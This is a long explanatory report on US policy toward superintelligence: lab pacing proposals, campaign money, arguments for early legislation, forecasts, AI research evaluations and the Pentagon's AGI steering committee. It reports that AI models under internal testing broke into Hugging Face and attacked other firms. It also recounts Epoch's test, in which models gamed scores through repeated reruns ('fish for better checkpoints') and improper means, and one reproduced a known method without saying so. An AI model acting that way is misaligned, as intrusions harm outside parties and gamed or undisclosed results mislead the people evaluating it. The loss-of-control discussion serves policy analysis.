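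Advocates find it harder to endorse a bill when they dislike part of it. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, which many safety groups had long wanted. It would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far and reported that safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough. The policy writer Anton Leicht favored the trade because it would start building federal capacity at once, while waiting for a better bill from a Democratic Congress would lose time.

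Other groups saw only drawbacks in the preemption bill. According to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, the advocacy group Demand Progress and more than 130 others told congressional leaders that states were the only enforcers protecting the public from AI. Demand Progress cited deepfakes, harm to children, and the use of AI in decisions about health care and jobs. These concerns have little to do with superintelligence, but the groups that hold them can help block a bill that safety advocates want. One of the signers, Public Citizen, had also backed the March declaration, which included a prohibition on superintelligence. In November, voters gave these groups the Democratic Congress that Leicht had been unwilling to wait for.

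### Employees and companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, including Amodei, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo* gave an early breakdown of 550 signers from Anthropic, 369 from OpenAI, 202 from Google and 73 from Meta.

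The signers of the frontier lab employees' open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to the text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the tools are for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". According to thezvi, OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

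The employees turned to the government because the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet if they all defect, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and barely changes how fast the field moves.

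The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted companies to coordinate the pace of AI development among themselves. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, they said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei has made the most detailed proposals of any company leader, and they became stricter over 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as slow to act. Anthropic then published a framework that would let the government block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

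On 12 September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and on 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them in more detail:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
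- Government agencies, or private testers with a government license, would test the models, and the government could block the unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
- A more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
- The government could stop training or deployment if a model passed set capability thresholds before its safeguards had caught up.

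The June framework focused on deployment. The November plan also covers work inside the company, where models were still being tested when they attacked other firms in the summer. The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in recursive self-improvement by giving them time to study each model before it is used to speed up work on the next.

Anthropic now observes its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead, which explains why Amodei wants a law that binds every company. He still considers a pause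 or a stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI moved in the same direction on September 14th, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing does not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

A later company statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes two principles. The first is a limit on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. This limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

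The first principle is stricter in one respect than the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers would allow any superintelligence that scientists judged safe and the public wanted. OpenAI would limit even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what people intend, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. But OpenAI also considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and it discusses shared standards among developers but does not ask Congress for a law.

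OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester records the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raises *e* to the power of that average. Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

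Perplexity is easy to compute once a model exists, and it tracks the model's ability more directly than training compute does. But scores are comparable only if every company uses the same test text and adjusts for differences in how models split words into pieces. A developer could also cheat by training on the test. And scores on ordinary text miss much of what a model gains from later training and from tools, the same weakness that Heim and Koessler found in compute thresholds. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it wants other evaluations alongside perplexity. For the first threshold, it would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

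Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has also urged the industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wrote that people should stop treating superintelligence as inevitable, but proposed no legislation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

People who want a ban were unimpressed by Amodei's November plan. Representative Casar replied the same night, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of building leading models to set an example on safety. In thezvi's view, other companies may copy Anthropic's safety practices, but they also respond by racing harder, and even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

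### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers the rules that should restrain it, often to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic on X in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and has since called Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture too. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar point in September, calling companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for the November plan outside Anthropic.

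Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, gave the most familiar version of the argument, saying that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". Amodei had answered this in October 2025, writing that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that it had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's law. The June framework also has an exemption, which would almost certainly cover a startup of Argil's size. But exemptions for small companies do not help a newcomer with enough money to train a frontier model. It would have to meet all the requirements at once, while Anthropic already follows several of them.

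Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. InfoCom reports that he would let states pass stricter rules than the federal ones and would leave companies liable for the harm they cause even when they comply. A company looking for protection would normally ask for federal rules to override state ones and for compliance to shield it from liability.

Some critics suspect Anthropic of wanting to suppress open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting them, Willison notes, but it replied that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

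A second version of the charge concerns the testers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that AI safety is a small world in which Anthropic, its funders and the outside auditors have close financial and personal ties, so independent testing would amount to control by friends. The field is indeed small, and a testing law would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. Under the November plan, the government would license any private testers, so their independence would depend on who wrote the licensing rules and who paid for the tests.

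Le Pogam also objected that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but didn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. This objection is stronger than the one about startups because it applies to every proposal that lets the government block a model.

People can distrust the AI companies and still support regulation. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Common Dreams in *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires". But Greer wanted Congress to act, on the advice of independent experts and the communities most affected. Sacks and Greer agree about the companies' motives but draw opposite conclusions about regulation, which suggests that those motives are a poor guide to whether Congress should act. Hinton, Bengio and the unions have no AI company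 to protect, and they want stricter limits than Amodei does.

### Political money

AI companies and their executives are paying for both sides of the election fight. Leading the Future, which campaigns against what it considers excessive regulation, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *No AI money in politics*, an Action Network petition by the PAC's opponents, puts its funds at $200 million and says they come from OpenAI, Palantir and venture capital executives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a founding donor and gave his own money. He is therefore supporting candidates who favor lighter rules while OpenAI publicly supports limits on superintelligence.

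On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want AI safeguards. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that the group would try to win over Republicans and conservatives. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the group in February 2026. The donation is the best-documented case of the kind of tie Hot Air complains about, though the money goes to politics, not testing.

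| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $200 million, by its opponents' count | Elect candidates who favor lighter regulation |
| Public First Action | $15 million | Build conservative support for AI safeguards |
| Future of Life Institute | $8 million | Advertise to voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina |
| Irreplaceable | Seven figures | Campaign for a freeze on frontier AI |

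The table exaggerates the gap because the first figure is an organization's total funds, while the others each cover a single campaign. Even so, opponents of strict rules appear to have far more money. Senator Sanders complained on the Senate floor in December about "hundreds of millions of dollars" in campaign contributions and lobbying by large technology companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

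Groups with less money can threaten to mobilize voters. In October, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

The policy groups' funding is harder to trace. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but advocacy nonprofits generally do not have to name theirs, so the public record depends on what they or their donors choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute says that most of its money came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, a platform that Democratic campaigns use. ARI's president, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, also helped found Public First Action, so he has a leading role both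 in drafting AI legislation and in electing the people who will vote on it.

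## Why legislate before superintelligence exists?

Advocates who want Congress to legislate before superintelligence exists usually give three reasons: the harm could be irreversible, governments build institutions more slowly than companies improve AI, and governments may later lose the power to restrain AI at all. These reasons don't require certainty that superintelligence is coming, but they are stronger if it could come soon, and the evidence on timing is mixed.

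### The case for acting early

The argument from irreversible harm has two premises:

1. A superintelligence that escaped human control, or that a small group used to seize power, could do harm that nobody could undo.
2. Lawmakers usually learn by trial and error, which fails when the first error leaves nobody able to correct it.
3. Therefore, rules against this kind of harm have to be in force before it happens.

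Few people dispute the second premise, so most of the disagreement is about the first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extends the first premise well beyond runaway AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. A later, more capable AI could not restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it. On its own, though, the argument would justify rules against any imaginable catastrophe, so it also needs an estimate of how likely the harm is.

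The argument from slow institutions is about speed:

1. A new agency, treaty or licensing system takes years to set up.
2. AI can improve a great deal in months, and may improve faster as it takes over more AI research.
3. Therefore, a government that waits for dangerous AI to appear will not have its institutions ready in time.

Colorado's experience supports the first premise. More than two years after passing a law on AI decisions, the state is still not enforcing any version of it. For the second premise, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's own coding agents. In March 2026 they succeeded at an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October at 46%.

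MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the scientific and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Events would speed up, but people would still think at their usual speed and institutions would keep their schedules. In 2020, for example, the Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings 15 days ahead. Congress can pass a law quickly after a shock, but training inspectors takes longer.

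Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the argument about losing power:

1. Governments may one day conclude that they must slow or halt AI development.
2. They can do so only while they can find the chips, while dangerous models take a large and visible number of chips to train, and while nobody has yet trained one.
3. All of these conditions are eroding, and some of the changes are close to permanent.
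4. Therefore, governments that want to keep the choice must act before they need it.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a ban. But someone who thinks a halt today would be a mistake could still accept this argument, because it is only for keeping a halt possible.

The third condition matters so much because training is far easier to police than use. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone can then run it on a few. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted, because the parameters of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

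Barnett lists 15 ways for governments to lose control, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| What goes wrong | Examples | How reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of hardware | Smuggled chips, new chip factories, tampering with monitors | Mostly difficult |
| Training thresholds stop working | Better algorithms, training spread over many small sites | Difficult or almost impossible |
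| Somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model | The developer keeps it, publishes it, or lets it spread by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics turns against restraint | Economic dependence on AI, company lobbying, states that refuse inspection | Mostly reversible |

Better algorithms may be the most certain way for compute thresholds to weaken, since algorithms are improving anyway. Barnett cites estimates that these improvements cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so thresholds could weaken much faster than DeepMind's range of 3 to 6 implies. If this went on long enough, somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and no compute threshold would cover it.

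Barnett's argument is weakest on timing. He concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. He concludes that governments should act early to be safe. That is reasonable, but a warning without a date is hard to test, and someone could have given the same advice in 2020 or could give it in 2035.

Barnett's recommendations are modest compared with a ban. Governments would locate existing stockpiles of chips, require tamper-resistant location trackers in new ones, fund research on monitoring, make companies report capabilities and incidents, and talk to China. No company would have to stop training. Barnett would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, have them rent computing power from large data centers, and keep chip production in few hands. Concentrating hardware makes it easier for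 a government to shut down, but also easier for a government or company to abuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, want data centers and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, with many parties able to use the best AI, so that nobody can monopolize it.

### Which preparations can wait

Some people who expect superintelligence think the only problem to work on beforehand is making it do what people intend, because nothing else will matter if that fails, and the superintelligence can solve the rest if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Scientists gain little by searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and rules for nanotechnology can probably wait, since it is likely to come late.

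They think four kinds of preparation cannot wait:

- Some dangers come before the AI that could help with them. AI may distort public debate, or help someone seize power, before it is good enough to govern either problem.
- Early precedents last. The Outer Space Treaty has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years, and countries are now setting norms on autonomous weapons.
- Some work is slow whoever helps with it, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing leaders whose terms run for years.
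- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but the winner of a race would have no reason to share.

They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the acceleration has begun, such as the point when AI has automated half the labor of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, a string of modest advances could pass unnoticed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its model research. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that the proposed threshold may be reached soon.

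Under this sorting, Congress would start with laws that gather information, build expertise and limit who can control the most capable systems. Detailed engineering standards for a superintelligence can wait because nobody knows how developers would build one.

### A worked example

A rough calculation can show how much the timing matters. All the numbers here are invented.

Preparing for superintelligence now is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose preparing now costs $20 billion, and would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster caused by superintelligence from 30% to 20%. Being prepared would then reduce the expected loss by $1 trillion. Preparing now rather than later makes that difference only if superintelligence arrives before a government that waits could finish preparing. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected benefit of preparing now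 is $100 billion, five times the cost.

| What changes | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Compared with the $20 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | Five times the cost |
| Early arrival is unlikely | 2% | $1 trillion | $20 billion | Break-even |
| Early arrival is likely | 50% | $1 trillion | $500 billion | 25 times the cost |
| The disaster costs $100 trillion | 10% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 50 times the cost |
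| Preparation lowers the risk by only 0.1 points | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | One-twentieth of the cost |

Whether to legislate early depends mostly on how much loss the preparation would avoid. A 10% chance of early arrival can rise at most tenfold, but the loss avoided has no such ceiling, and it falls to zero if the preparation does not work. So two people who agree on the forecast can reach opposite conclusions because one doubts that a new federal office would prevent anything. Public debate concentrates on dates, but there is much less evidence on whether the proposed measures would help.

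The formula also overstates the benefit of acting early in one respect. Suppose preparation takes three years. A government that starts in January 2027 finishes at the end of 2029, and one that waits two years finishes at the end of 2031. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, both are late. Starting early has its full benefit only if superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2031, when the first government has finished preparing and the second has not.

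A cautious hypothetical forecaster might give a 6% chance that superintelligence arrives before 2030 and a 4% chance that it arrives in the following two years, while an alarmed one might give 60% and 10%. The simple formula uses 10% for the first forecaster and 70% for the second, but the chance that the early start makes the difference is only 4% for the first and 10% for the second. Very short forecasts therefore strengthen the case for slow institution-building less than one might expect. They better support measures that work within months, or pacing, which would give the slower measures time to finish.

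### Forecasts of a 2027 breakthrough

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote the 2025 scenario "AI 2027". In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Such AI would meet many definitions of superintelligence, though perhaps not DeepMind's stricter one.

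Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

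They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Run their full model, keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speedup per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
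| Extend the speedup that researchers report for themselves | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods rely on data from the same company over the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Infobae adds that the index behind the estimate may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress but had little confidence in that finding.

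The forecasters have also changed their minds often. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* reports that at the end of 2025 they had pushed their estimate for superintelligence back to about 2034. They then moved their estimates earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, changed his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but lawmakers who tied a plan to any one of these dates would have had to rewrite it within months.

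The blogger thezvi accepts most of the new evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that plans should not assume the breakthrough will come after 2027, but should still work if it does.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts the arrival of "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In September 2026 he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that he raised the figure to 65% in November, after AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That is similar to the top of the AI Futures Project's range, but for a far weaker system. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* adds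 that he expected full AGI, able to match the highest human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI. On that schedule, superintelligence would probably come in the 2030s.

### Tests of whether AI can do research alone

Epoch AI directly tested for the ability that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. Epoch compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans recently invented in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

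Neither model came close to the improvement that SDPO gives. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method slowed training and Sol had gained part of its score by improper means. After correcting for both, the researchers credited it with 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

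Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory without mentioning it. The models therefore struggled both to think of an idea and to carry it out. But the test used only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

An earlier study supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors review the agents' work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents had six days and $3,000 for model use, but spent less than half the money. They dropped their most ambitious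 ideas on the first day and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were so low that this probably did not change the outcome.

AI agents do much better when a computer can score their progress. Anthropic had nine of them work on a problem in which a weak model must teach a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days with existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

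Together these results explain how Anthropic could be moving twice as fast while AI still fails at independent research. METR measured people working with AI, who can choose a promising question, hand over the parts that are easy to score and throw out bad results. Epoch measured AI working alone. OpenAI's agents show a similar split, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

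The tests also go out of date quickly. METR's estimate drew on unreleased models that were newer than the two in Epoch's main test. In late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A government that waits for a clear signal may not get one. The 2027 forecasts depend on AI learning to judge which research is worth doing, and no public test has yet shown that it can. But the evidence does not justify putting the chance that superintelligence arrives early near zero.

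### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, considers all this too speculative. According to tportal, he dismissed "AI 2027" as science fiction, and in June 2026 he predicted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that nobody would build AGI this decade. The policy writer Dean Ball had answered this kind of objection in February, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, by pointing out that every leading American laboratory openly plans to automate AI research. He called for dull, targeted policy without "hysterics". Marcus's forecast rules out AGI for only about three more years, roughly as long as the worked example allows for building an institution. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2047. Someone who still expects that date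 could reasonably postpone most of the work, but would need to explain why the progress of 2026 had not changed their estimate.

Another objection is that planning for superintelligence draws attention from the harm AI does now. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, worries about both. According to tportal, he told The Independent that the problems already exist and AI only spreads them faster. But he also thinks unsafe AI could become the last technology people build. Incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protections, all of which Barnett recommends, would help regulators find discriminatory products as well as dangerous ones.

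The conflict arises when lawmakers give up one kind of protection to get the other, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which paired frontier safety rules with limits on state law. But Congress could plan for superintelligence without making that trade.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, worries that early rules would write mistaken assumptions into law. In October 2026 he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The history of S. 5616 supports his concern, since its pre-release review would have come too late for the attacks of summer 2026. The long life of the Outer Space Treaty also supports it, since a bad precedent can last just as long.

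The best reply is that some rules depend less than others on predicting how AI will develop. A duty to report what models can do relies on few assumptions, and the reports would help lawmakers correct other rules. A fixed compute threshold relies on many assumptions, so it needs an expiry date or an agency with the power to update it. Hassabis himself also expects AGI within two to three years, so a government that waited until it understood the technology might write its first rules after AGI had arrived.

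The last objection is that the warnings are publicity for the companies. Some of the suspicion comes from inside the industry. Marcus quotes Hassabis, in January 2026, saying that nobody should turn AGI into a "marketing term" for commercial gain. Hassabis has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). METR's report on Anthropic's rapid progress appeared as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well have read it as good news.

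Barnett answers that companies have more to gain from stopping restraints than from inviting them, and expects them to lobby against restraints, as several already do. That is true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't rule out self-interest in a particular company's warnings. There is also evidence both for and against the related charge of regulatory capture. It is more useful to check the warnings against evidence that doesn't rely on the companies' word. Epoch's results came from outside the laboratories and made AI look less capable than the companies' plans imply. METR's results also came from outside researchers, but those researchers depended on Anthropic for access, and the public cannot see most of the evidence. Mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it supports, would make it easier to distinguish real warnings from promotion.

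## What has Congress enacted so far?

Congress has passed no law that limits the development of superintelligence. It has come closest in section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 (Public Law 119-60), which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The section orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. In the same act, section 1533 covers testing the AI that the military uses, and section 6601 covers protecting advanced AI from foreign theft and sabotage. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been part of the annual defense bill.

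### What section 1535 requires

The text in AGORA gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to create the committee. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The law names 11 other posts: the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department. The law reserves no seat for a civilian agency, an AI company or an independent scientist. Outsiders can join only through a category for "innovation centers", which may belong to regional networks that include companies and universities.

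The committee has six duties:

- It must write a policy for how the Pentagon will evaluate, adopt and govern AI beyond today's systems, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI, and how it will reduce the risks.
- It must forecast, over several time horizons, how current and emerging technologies could lead to AGI. The list includes frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing, new chip designs and the infrastructure to run it all.
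- It must assess where adversaries' military use of AI is heading, including any attempt to build AGI.
- It must analyze how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect operations and future commanders.
- It must develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals.
- It must study the threat from adversaries who use advanced AI and propose ways to counter it.

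The fifth duty comes closest to addressing loss of control, though the section never uses that phrase. The guardrails should preserve "appropriate human decision making" to the extent practical, and the committee must assess how well people could override the AI. Suppose a future system coordinates air defenses across a region faster than any staff could follow. The committee would have to consider who could overrule it, by what technical means, and whether the commander was still in command in practice. The duty doesn't extend to whether a company should have built the system or how the company should have made it safe.

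The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027. The report may have a classified annex, but the Pentagon must publish the rest. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

Section 1535 mentions AGI four times but never defines it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds human abilities "across any task". Kraus used a looser standard, AI that could automate most jobs that depend on human thinking. AI could meet Kraus's standard years before it meets IBM's. OpenAI's president has said that the company's Astra model may count as AGI, so the committee could reasonably treat AGI as either a distant prospect or a product already on sale.

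The missing definition matters less than it might, because the first duty covers any AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, whatever people call it. But the law sets no date for deciding which systems count as "existing". Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, would probably have qualified when Congress passed the law, but it will have existed for at least nine months by the time the report is due. A committee that reads the phrase literally has to keep changing which systems it studies as companies release new models. Congress probably wanted this, but it is awkward for a committee that meets quarterly.

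### From S. 2604 to Public Law 119-60

The committee began as a bill by Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025) would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee with the same members and deadlines. AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025) lists one cosponsor, a Democrat, and no action after Rounds introduced the bill on 31 July 2025.

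Congress took up the idea in the defense bill instead. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the Senate's defense bill, S. 2296, as a companion to Rounds's bill. The Senate passed that defense bill on 9 October by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The final clause drew on both chambers' versions.

The two chambers then skipped a conference committee, as they had for several recent defense bills. Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a single text and released it on 8 December as an amendment to an unrelated bill, S. 1071. The House passed it two days later by 312 to 112, and the Senate followed on 17 December, again by 77 to 20 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Two days is little time to read 1,259 pages, so most members who voted for the bill may not have known that it included the committee.

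The name was the least important change.

| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Policy for AI beyond existing systems | No such duty | The first duty |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI | For "risk-informed" adoption, governance and oversight of advanced AI |
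| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
| Human override | Not mentioned | The committee must assess it |
| Paying for it | Ideas such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | A broad estimate of money, staff and infrastructure |
| Partnerships with companies | Part of the strategy | Not mentioned |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
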